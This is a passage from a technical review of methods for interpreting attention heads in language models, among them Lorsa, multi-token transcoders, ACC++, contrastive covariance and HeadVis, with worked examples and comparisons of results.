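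In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that some behaviours are spread over several attention heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when you view a few heads together.

The existing candidates are not clear examples of attention superposition in a language model. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package for training sparse stand-ins, lists an example "in the wild", but it comes from a model that plays Othello. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* comes closer. In its four-layer language model, the query component that directs attention to recent tokens acts across several heads. However, one of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so the behaviour is recognisable from that head alone. The heads also read from largely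 different parts of the residual stream, so they seem to share a rule for where to attend but copy different information.

### Sparse autoencoders on the attention output

The simplest approach keeps the attention layer and trains a sparse autoencoder on its output. The autoencoder rewrites the sum of all the heads' contributions as a few features. In the example above, these features could include "say Sally" with a strength of 2 but not "end of sentence", because the heads' contributions to "end of sentence" cancel in the sum.

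With frozen attention, you can split a feature's input exactly between heads and attended tokens. For a feature with encoder vector e_f, the contribution of head h and token j is

α_h(i, j) × (e_f · W_O,h W_V,h x_j)

This shows where the information came from and which heads carried it, but not why they attended there.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added these attention features to attribution graphs that used cross-layer transcoders. The new nodes showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information. An ordinary edge leaves this out because it sums over every route. The researchers found the addition moderately useful, but less useful than they had expected. Many of the attention features resembled features already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them.

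They also tested whether behaviours extend over several layers by training one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model together. It needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers to reach the same error. If the two layers share behaviours, replacing each layer separately will split each shared behaviour in two.

An attention-output autoencoder needs no changes for an efficient design, because it operates on the result computed from the keys, values and patterns. *Gemma Scope 2* includes one for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which combine sliding windows with grouped-query attention. No comparable set appears to exist for a model with latent attention.

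### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder replaces what the heads copy but keeps their attention patterns. It computes sparse features at every token, as an ordinary transcoder does. Each feature then moves along its own fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns, and a decoder vector writes the result at the token it reaches:

output(i) = sum over f and j of (sum over h of β_f,h α_h(i, j)) × a_f(j) d_f

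Here a_f(j) is the activation of feature f at token j, and d_f is the feature's decoder vector. The weight β_f,h is how much head h contributes to moving feature f, and it is the same on every prompt. An extra "head" attends only to the current token, which lets a feature stay at the same token.

Suppose head 1 gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.8 and head 2 gives it 0.3. A feature with weights of 1 and −0.5 for these heads then moves information from "Sally" with a strength of 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

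Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on the 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features mostly relied on heads already known to perform induction, and many of them had nearly identical weights.

To test for superposition, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for superposition. But a feature that can mix patterns is more flexible than one tied to a single head, so it might fit better even if each head did something recognisable on its own. The result is therefore compatible with the later statement that no confirmed example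 exists.

Multi-token transcoders inherit the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain them. The patterns already reflect the mechanism that produced them, so a token outside the window, or one that an indexer didn't select, has a weight of zero in every mixture. DeepSeek-V4 would be harder to handle because its heads attend to merged entries instead of single tokens, and each coordinate of an entry weights those tokens differently. The published results come from Anthropic's internal model, so they don't show how well the method works on windowed, grouped or latent attention.

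### How Lorsa works

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious idea, training a new attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original. They found a few interpretable heads, but couldn't solve the training problems. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) is a version of this idea that He and colleagues trained on every layer of two models.

A Lorsa layer has thousands of small heads, called units here to distinguish them from the model's own heads. Each unit works as follows:

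1. It computes queries, keys and an attention pattern in the usual way, with newly learned matrices.
2. At each token, it computes a value that is a single number, the dot product of the residual stream with a vector w_v.
3. It averages these numbers using the attention pattern, which gives the unit's activation.
4. At each position, only the units with the largest activations stay on.
5. Each remaining unit multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector w_o and adds the result to the layer's output.

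Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's. If a unit attends to "Sally" with a weight of 0.8 and to one other token with a weight of 0.2, and the values at those tokens are 3 and 0.5, its activation is 2.4 + 0.1 = 2.5. You can therefore see which earlier token an activation came from.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
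| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Independent QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Training context in tokens | 256 | 1,024 |

Units share QK circuits to save parameters. He and colleagues would have preferred a simple QK circuit for each unit, but performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. It also fell when there were fewer independent QK circuits than original heads. In the Llama version, 128 units therefore share one full-sized QK circuit. Each group resembles an ordinary head whose 128 value dimensions can switch on or off separately.

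### What Lorsa units do

Some units in Llama-3.1-8B handle arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in a similar way.

He and colleagues measured how interpretable the units are by having a language model describe them and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons with attention-output autoencoders on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15.

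They also estimated how many original heads each Pythia unit draws on by counting the fewest heads that account for 90% of its output. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. These figures are from an appendix and imply that about half of the units are spread over several heads, whereas the main text gives about 25%. The main text may count only units that draw on three or more heads.

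Both figures are weak evidence of superposition, because a replacement layer can merge two heads that do the same job into one unit even when no behaviour was hidden in the original layer. For example, one Pythia unit performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads, but each head is recognisable as an induction head on its own.

Lorsa can also split a single behaviour across several units. A general copying head needs many output directions, but a Lorsa unit has only one, so Pythia's copying appears as separate units for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian words. Luger and colleagues expect the same splitting in attention-output autoencoders and multi-token transcoders, which also write each feature in a single direction. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural choice for the number of output directions per behaviour, but found a continuous range of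 cluster sizes.

Most Lorsa units are never active, which wastes much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this problem to initializing the units with random weights when attention outputs occupy only some of the available directions. Initializing each group of units with the weights of one original head greatly reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

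### Does Lorsa attend for the same reasons as the model?

In Llama-3.1-8B, every four query heads share one set of keys. He et al. deliberately left this sharing out of Lorsa and report that doing so didn't hurt performance. But Lorsa can reproduce the layer's output well and still attend to tokens for different reasons than the original layer does.

The eight key matrices in a Llama layer can together read at most 1,024 of the residual stream's 4,096 independent directions, while the 256 Lorsa key matrices are together large enough to read all 4,096. A Lorsa unit can therefore attend to a token because of a feature that the original layer's keys discard.

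Suppose features A and B almost always occur together in the training text, and the original key matrices pass on A but map B to zero. A Lorsa unit that attends because of B would match the original output nearly as well as one that attends because of A, and QK attribution would correctly attribute that unit's attention to B. But deleting B from the input to the original layer's keys would have no effect. On text with B but not A, the unit would attend to a token that the original layer would not attend to.

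You can rule out the clearest cases with little computation by multiplying the feature's decoder vector by each of the eight original key matrices. If all eight results are close to zero, no head in the layer can attend because of that feature, whatever the Lorsa unit does. Otherwise, you still need to change the feature in the original model and see whether attention shifts.

He and colleagues ran a test that bears on this question. They compared three ways of setting Lorsa's query and key matrices and measured how much of the variation in the layer's output each version failed to reproduce:

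| Query and key matrices | Variation not reproduced |
|---|---|
| Random start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and kept fixed | 12.4% |

They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original matrices don't contain. The original layer computes its output with exactly those matrices, so it can't need anything beyond them, and the advantage must come from Lorsa's constraints. A head that mixes two behaviours has a pattern that suits neither perfectly. A new pattern could isolate one of them, as the method intends, or it could follow a shortcut like the one through feature B. The reconstruction error doesn't distinguish these cases, but the gap is only about one percentage point, so researchers could keep the original matrices and lose little accuracy.

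Another option is to train the stand-in on the attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues were developing such a method, called QK diagonalization. Separate encoders turn one head's queries and keys into features, and each query feature can interact only with its paired key feature. Training compares the resulting attention pattern with the original head's pattern, so a shortcut would at least have to reproduce where the head attends.

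Lorsa has been tried on grouped-query attention, but only by ignoring the groups. Ignoring the structure of latent attention would leave more room for error, because a DeepSeek-V3 layer can read at most 576 of 7,168 directions for its keys. For a sliding-window layer, Lorsa would need to copy the window mask. If it were trained on 1,024-token contexts with Gemma 3's 1,024-token window, every earlier token would be inside the window, so the units couldn't learn to ignore tokens outside it. He et al. don't report results for latent or sliding-window attention.

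### Complete replacement models

A complete replacement model uses transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for the attention layers. OpenMOSS introduced these models in February 2026. The public graphs are for Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia labels their Lorsa layers as having about 16,000 units, with 64 active at each token.

In these graphs, information that moves between tokens has to pass through a Lorsa node. For a source feature s at token j, the edge into a Lorsa unit at token i is

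A(s→unit) = a_s × α(i, j) × (w_v · d_s)

where α is now the unit's own attention weight. Each step has its own node, so a token that relays information becomes visible, as long as the pruning step doesn't remove it.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the graphs also trace a unit's attention scores. In a complete replacement model, the residual stream is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs, constant terms and errors, so you can expand a score into pairs of features without training separate autoencoders on the residual stream. The interface lists the largest pairs and the totals for single features.

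Replacing both the attention and MLP layers also avoids the gradients through real MLPs that Kamath and colleagues had to rely on. But they had rejected this approach because errors built up. Whether complete replacement models avoid that problem depends on how much of a graph their features explain.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores to measure this. Both scale the strengths of a node's incoming edges so that they add up to 100%.

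The replacement score is the share of influence on the output, traced back along all paths, that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. The figures of 37% and 61% given earlier for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders are replacement scores. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

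Suppose a graph has one feature, which supplies 80% of the output's input. An error node supplies the other 20%. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 67%. The completeness score is higher because it counts each explained step, even when an error occurs earlier on the same path.

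Neither OpenMOSS's announcement nor Neuronpedia's page gives these scores for the Qwen3-1.7B graphs. The scores wouldn't be directly comparable with those for transcoders alone, because a graph that freezes the original heads uses their exact attention weights and OV matrices and so has no attention errors. Replacing the heads adds error nodes, so the scores can fall even though the graph explains more. Both scores are also computed only from the edges, which treat attention patterns as constants, so a graph could score 100% on both even if its Lorsa units attended for the wrong reasons.

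The scores are more useful for comparing similar stand-ins for the same model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base divide their active features between layers. Its version left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the usual training method, and both scores improved. So even a good recent stand-in for the MLPs misses more than a quarter of the variation, and replacing attention could add further errors.

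*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the replacement score measures reconstruction and doesn't show whether the model still behaves like the original with all its replacement parts in place. To test that, you would run the model without error corrections and compare its predictions with the original's. In the paper's comparison, transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as some sparse versions of the model's own neurons, but changed the model's predictions considerably more. The same test would suit complete replacement models, where the attention layers' outputs can also diverge from the original's.

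Qwen3-1.7B uses grouped-query attention, so complete replacement models exist for one efficient attention design. The open question about Lorsa's keys applies to them too. No one appears to have built a complete replacement model for a model with sliding windows or latent attention.

### Training the model itself to attend less

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, changes the model instead of building a stand-in. It adds a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens is

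p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−q_i · k_j))

where q_i and k_j are the head's query and key. The head computes its usual attention pattern, then sets the weight to zero wherever the gate is closed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target.

The gate uses the same dot product as the attention score, so QK attribution can explain both. But a token's gate doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores. It opens 95% of the time when the dot product is 3 and 5% of the time when it is −3. A feature pair that adds the same amount to every token's score leaves the softmax unchanged but opens more gates. So you can't ignore such pairs, as is also the case with learned attention sinks.

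Retraining GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens raised its loss only from 3.48 to about 3.50 and left an average of just 0.22% of the pairs in each head open. That is fewer than ten pairs per head for the whole sequence, so most tokens attend to nothing in most heads. In OLMo-7B, retrained on sequences of 512 tokens, 0.44% stayed open. Selecting a fixed number of tokens per query, as DeepSeek's indexer does, couldn't produce a pattern as sparse as GPT-2's, because every query would still attend to at least one token.

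The circuits became smaller too. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, it took 61 heads to explain 90% of the original model's preference for the right answer, compared with nine in the retrained model.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and retrained GPT-2 to see how attention carries the edges of an attribution graph. Both had replacement scores above 80%. The researchers then removed all paths through one head, or through one query-key pair within a head, and measured how much each edge changed. On average over ten graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to reach 90% of an edge's attribution.

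For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original. The keys of the five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large". The paper describes this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, but they found that "opposite" features acted through the queries in Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku may solve the task differently, or the retraining may have changed how GPT-2 does it. Running the same analysis on the original GPT-2's queries and keys would help distinguish these explanations.

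Neither GPT-2 nor OLMo-7B uses windowed, grouped or latent attention. The attribution graphs cover only GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B required too much compute. Grouped-query attention would be a natural next test. Each query head would have its own gates, even though the heads in a group share keys. If only one head in a group had an open gate to a token, removing a feature from that token's value would affect only that head, but removing it from the key could still affect the others, because the softmax counts a token's score even when its gate is closed.

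## Tracing attention in the original model's own heads

QK attribution keeps the model's own heads and explains their attention scores directly, which avoids the risk that a replacement layer attends to tokens for different reasons than the model does. Several newer methods do this without a sparse autoencoder, so they work on models that have no trained features. But a head may do several unrelated things, which these methods have to explain together.

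### Splitting a QK matrix into single directions

QK attribution splits an attention score by feature, but you can also split it using only the head's weights. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's QK matrix, it gives

score(i, j) = sum over k of σ_k × (x_i · u_k) × (v_k · x_j)

Each piece compares one direction at the query position, u_k, with one direction at the key position, v_k, and σ_k is the strength of the piece. A head has at most as many pieces as each of its query vectors has dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small.

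In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that most scores each come from only a few pieces. They ran GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. For each score, they discarded the largest set of pieces that together added nothing to it. This usually left 20 or fewer pieces, often just two or three, and which ones remained depended on the prompt.

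This suggests that the directions work as channels, with an earlier component writing along a direction that a later head reads. Franco and colleagues cite *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) as evidence that the directions often match meaningful features. The mathematics doesn't guarantee a match, because the decomposition forces all the directions on one side to be at right angles to each other, and features needn't be. Also, if two pieces have equal strength, rotating their directions together gives a different but equally valid decomposition.

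### How ACC++ finds the cause of an attention weight

Franco and Crovella turned this idea into a tracing method, attention-causal communication (ACC), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). ACC++ is the improved version from 2026. To explain why a head at one position attends to another, it works as follows:

1. It splits the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components, which are the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs.
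2. It splits each output along the head's singular directions. What one component writes in one direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight.
4. It removes candidates, starting with the highest estimate, and recomputes the attention weight each time. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the explanation. The same procedure works on the key side, where a signal is removed from every token that the head can attend to. For a head in the last layer of Gemma-2 2B, there are 226 earlier components and up to 256 directions, which gives up to about 58,000 candidates.

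The estimates in the third step come from integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of the attention weight while all the scores grow together from zero to their actual values. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, A and B, and three signals contribute to its scores:

| Signal | Added to A's score | Added to B's score | Estimated effect on A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
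| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.39 | 0.08 |

A's score is 3 and B's is 1.61, so A gets 0.8 of the attention. The estimates add up to 0.3, the difference between this weight and an equal split. Signal 1 raises both scores equally, so it has no effect on the pattern, although it would seem the most important if you looked only at A's score. Signal 3 isn't part of A's score, but it increases A's weight by lowering B's score. Removing signal 2 alone lowers A's weight to 0.6, below a threshold of 0.7.

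ACC++ builds a graph by starting from the components that directly raise the answer's logit. It explains each attention head among them, then explains the heads that sent signals to those heads. It needs only one run of the model and no trained replacement components. A trace takes 5 to 10 seconds for the small models and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B.

ACC++ doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a signal, so it can leave much of a prediction unexplained. Franco and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card" and an unfinished French translation that should end in "carte". Two heads attended from the last French word to "card", and neither appeared in the trace for "lettre", the runner-up. The two heads supplied about 19% of the traced contribution to "carte", and four MLPs supplied 67%. Attribution graphs have the opposite gap, because they explain the MLPs with transcoders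 but freeze the attention patterns.

### Smaller graphs

ACC used a linear approximation of the softmax and chose components and directions separately. ACC++ changes both, which removes most of the graph. The table gives the average number of edges before and after:

| Model | IOI | Gendered pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 → 154 | 263 → 28 | 594 → 81 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 → 147 | 132 → 52 | 177 → 88 |
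| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 → 215 | 806 → 7 | not tested |

In the second task, the model picks the pronoun that fits a name. In the third, it completes a range of years with a later year.

The reduction is largest in Gemma-2 2B, where the IOI graph loses 97% of its edges and shrinks from 688 nodes to 87. Smaller graphs are easier to read but aren't necessarily more accurate. When compared with circuits other researchers found by intervention, ACC++ was about as accurate as ACC. Changing the signals in the running model provides better evidence, and it affected IOI performance more than changing random signals did.

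The graphs also show differences that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9 helps copy the right name whether that name comes first or second. When it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head responds to a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The label is based on the texts where the signal is strongest, which include pairs of variables in computer code. When the right name comes first, the head relies on vaguer signals about repeated structure.

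### Why fewer signals are interpretable in Gemma-2 2B

To measure how many signals have a describable meaning, Franco and colleagues collected between 13,000 and 22,000 signals per model from 100 IOI prompts. For each signal, they searched a text collection for the pairs of tokens where it was strongest. One language model wrote a description from 40 of these pairs, and a second model judged whether the description fitted 20 of them and 20 random pairs. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong pairs than for the random ones.

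| Model | Interpretable signals | Judge's median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 63% | 70% |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 65% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 60% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, and features from sparse autoencoders scored 76% in an earlier study. The threshold for "interpretable" is therefore fairly low, and fewer than a third of Gemma's signals meet it.

Gemma-2 2B is the only one of the three models with grouped-query attention and sliding windows, but the windows can't have had a direct effect. They cover 4,096 tokens, while the IOI prompts are one or two sentences long and the search used pieces of text only 32 tokens long. The sharing of keys and values is also mild, with each set serving just two query heads.

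There are many other possible causes. Gemma-2 2B has about 16 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. *Gemma 2* reports that the model's queries have 256 numbers, compared with 64 in the two small models, and that it was trained to imitate a larger model's predictions instead of learning from the text alone. Its signals may also depend on context that a 32-token piece cuts off. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M differ by 13 points even though neither uses shared keys and values or sliding windows.

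Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention makes circuits more tractable, which would point the other way, but that comparison has similar problems. Google trained two versions of its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one with grouped-query attention and one with multi-head attention, and they performed about equally well on benchmarks. Running ACC++ on such a pair would isolate the effect of sharing keys and values, but all the models in the Gemma 2 release use grouped queries.

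### Contrastive covariance

ACC++ takes its directions from the weights and looks for their meaning afterwards. The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues starts from a meaning and looks for the directions. For a given property, such as a box's place in a list, it computes

ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

The table q kᵀ contains the product of each number in the query with each number in the key. The singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions for the property in both the query and the key.

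Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is 1 for the first box in a list and −1 for the second box. The other is always 1 and means "this is about a box". If you average over both boxes, you get

| | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First number × first number** | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Second number × second number** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mixed products** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

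The subtraction removes the part that raises every box's score and leaves the part that distinguishes the boxes.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads they had trained on artificial data, so they knew the right answer. The method recovered the correct number of directions for two properties as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. With too few dimensions, the head packed the properties into overlapping directions, and the method gave wrong counts. This is a reason for caution with real heads, which probably respond to many more than two properties.

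They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, which both use grouped-query attention. In the swapping experiments described earlier, the directions it found shifted much of the attention from one token to another, far more than random directions did.

The finding that each category takes up a single direction is less informative than these interventions. All the queries in a category's comparison are for the same category. If they otherwise vary independently of the keys, ΔC is the average query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, which always has a single direction. The counts for boxes don't have this problem, because the queries there vary along with the property.

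The interventions also measure only where the head attends, not how much the model's answer depends on that attention. Measuring this dependence in these two models would require ungrouping the keys first.

### What heads do on ordinary text

Both methods explain a head on prompts that researchers chose, and the head may behave differently on other text. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool that shows a head's attention over a large sample of ordinary text. It also groups similar queries and keys, and uses features from a trained dictionary to compute QK attributions for any pair of tokens. The team used it to study several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

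One early-layer head has three unrelated behaviours. It was already known to help the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The queries, keys and outputs for these behaviours form separate clusters, so the head probably processes them separately.

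The attributions suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but when researchers tried each year in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986. Even in a clear case like this one, an attribution that explains one example exactly doesn't show how the head will behave on others.

**Answer selection.** A head in the middle layers had seemed to pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also responded when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contained a feature marking some content as relevant, and the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

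These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is therefore that the head has one general behaviour. They looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description of this behaviour precise enough to test. If they are right, a QK attribution to the "correct answer" feature is accurate for its prompt but makes the head look more specialised than it is.

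**Same-set suppression.** Another middle-layer head attends to the item in a list that doesn't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one isn't. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's queries and keys explain why it attends more to the foreign city. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The head therefore pushes attention away from the matching cities, and the foreign city gets more attention because its competitors have lower scores. If you ran QK attribution only on the foreign city, you could easily miss this reason.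 The mechanism explains only part of what the head does, since the head is also active on some texts that don't mention places.

Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between keys. They add that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less, and they would like to see HeadVis applied to long contexts. This is a large gap for efficient attention, because the global layers handle long-distance attention in a windowed model.

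The public release includes the HeadVis interface and a browsable version covering every head in Gemma 3 1B, which combines grouped-query attention with local and global layers. Researchers who want to enter their own sentences or compute new attributions have to build those features themselves. The release includes no findings about Gemma's heads, so it remains open whether its local and global heads differ in how many behaviours they have. Browsing the heads could begin to answer this.

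### Why the rank of a QK circuit matters

Luger and colleagues describe four obstacles to breaking attention into interpretable units. Researchers don't yet know what such units look like in general, one head can have several behaviours, and one behaviour may be spread over several heads. The fourth concerns rank and would remain even if the other three were solved.

The rank of a QK matrix is the number of nonzero terms in its singular value decomposition. A head of rank one would multiply a single number from the query by a single number from the key, so two directions would describe it. A transcoder feature is similarly simple because it responds to one direction. Real heads can combine dozens or hundreds of terms.

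You can always list the pieces separately, as ACC++ does, but the softmax acts on their total, so no piece has its own attention pattern. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-one heads can't reproduce every real head. Most units might need a rank of only two to six, which researchers have interpreted before, but some might need nearly the full rank of a head. Lorsa's need for full-sized queries and keys fits this concern.

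Efficient attention doesn't make this easier. Sliding windows and shared keys don't change the maximum rank of each head. That maximum is 192 in DeepSeek-V3, from 128 content dimensions and 64 rotary ones, and 512 in DeepSeek-V4, where each head compares its query with an entry of 512 numbers.

On a single prompt, a head may use far fewer dimensions. *AttSVD* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the KV cache, found that keys take up many fewer effective dimensions than values. Its tests included Phi-4-14B and Qwen3-8B, which both use grouped-query attention. But a short list of directions is only helpful if you can say what each one means, and the paper warns that the directions it finds mix position with content and don't correspond to named concepts.

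*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tries to find better units of analysis by training weight components. In one case, two key components with similar roles tended to be important together with the same value components, which links where a head attends to what it copies. The paper does not yet examine how components interact across attention layers.

### Following credit back to the input

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduced UNPACK, which is available as the UnpackLM software. UNPACK starts with a component's contribution to the answer and traces it back through queries, keys and values to the input tokens. Like ACC++, it needs one run of the model and no trained features, but it also traces contributions through the MLPs.

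On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, the correct name received the most credit in 97% of cases. This fell to 21% when credit could pass only through keys. The method also recovered three known connections between groups of heads. Chen and colleagues assume that queries, keys and values each deserve a third of the credit, so we can't use the totals to determine whether an earlier component mattered more for where a head attended or for what it copied. They tested the method only on IOI, using GPT-2 Small and five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, all with multi-head attention.

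### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Softmax competition | Attention designs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | trained features | explains scores only | undisclosed (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| ACC++ | model weights and one run | included | multi-head; grouped and windowed (Gemma-2 2B) |
| Contrastive covariance | prompts that vary a chosen property | explains scores; interventions measure attention weights | grouped (Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B) |
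| HeadVis | a text sample; trained features for attributions | not studied so far | undisclosed (Claude 3.5 Haiku); viewer for Gemma 3 1B |
| UNPACK | model weights and one run | partly included | multi-head |

Contrastive covariance can directly test whether a head responds to a property you suspect. If you have no hypothesis, ACC++ can suggest one for a single prompt, and HeadVis can show whether it holds on other text. None of the published tests covers latent attention or a prompt longer than a model's sliding window.

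ACC++ would need changes to handle such prompts. Its threshold is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. With a constant of 2.5, the threshold is 0.125 for a 20-token prompt. At 131,072 tokens it is about 0.00002, and as many as 52,428 tokens could exceed it at a single query position. Franco and colleagues say they don't know how well the rule works in other settings.

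A local layer with a window of 128 tokens would be more manageable, because at most 51 tokens could exceed the threshold. In models with learned sinks, the calculation would also have to include the sink in the softmax.
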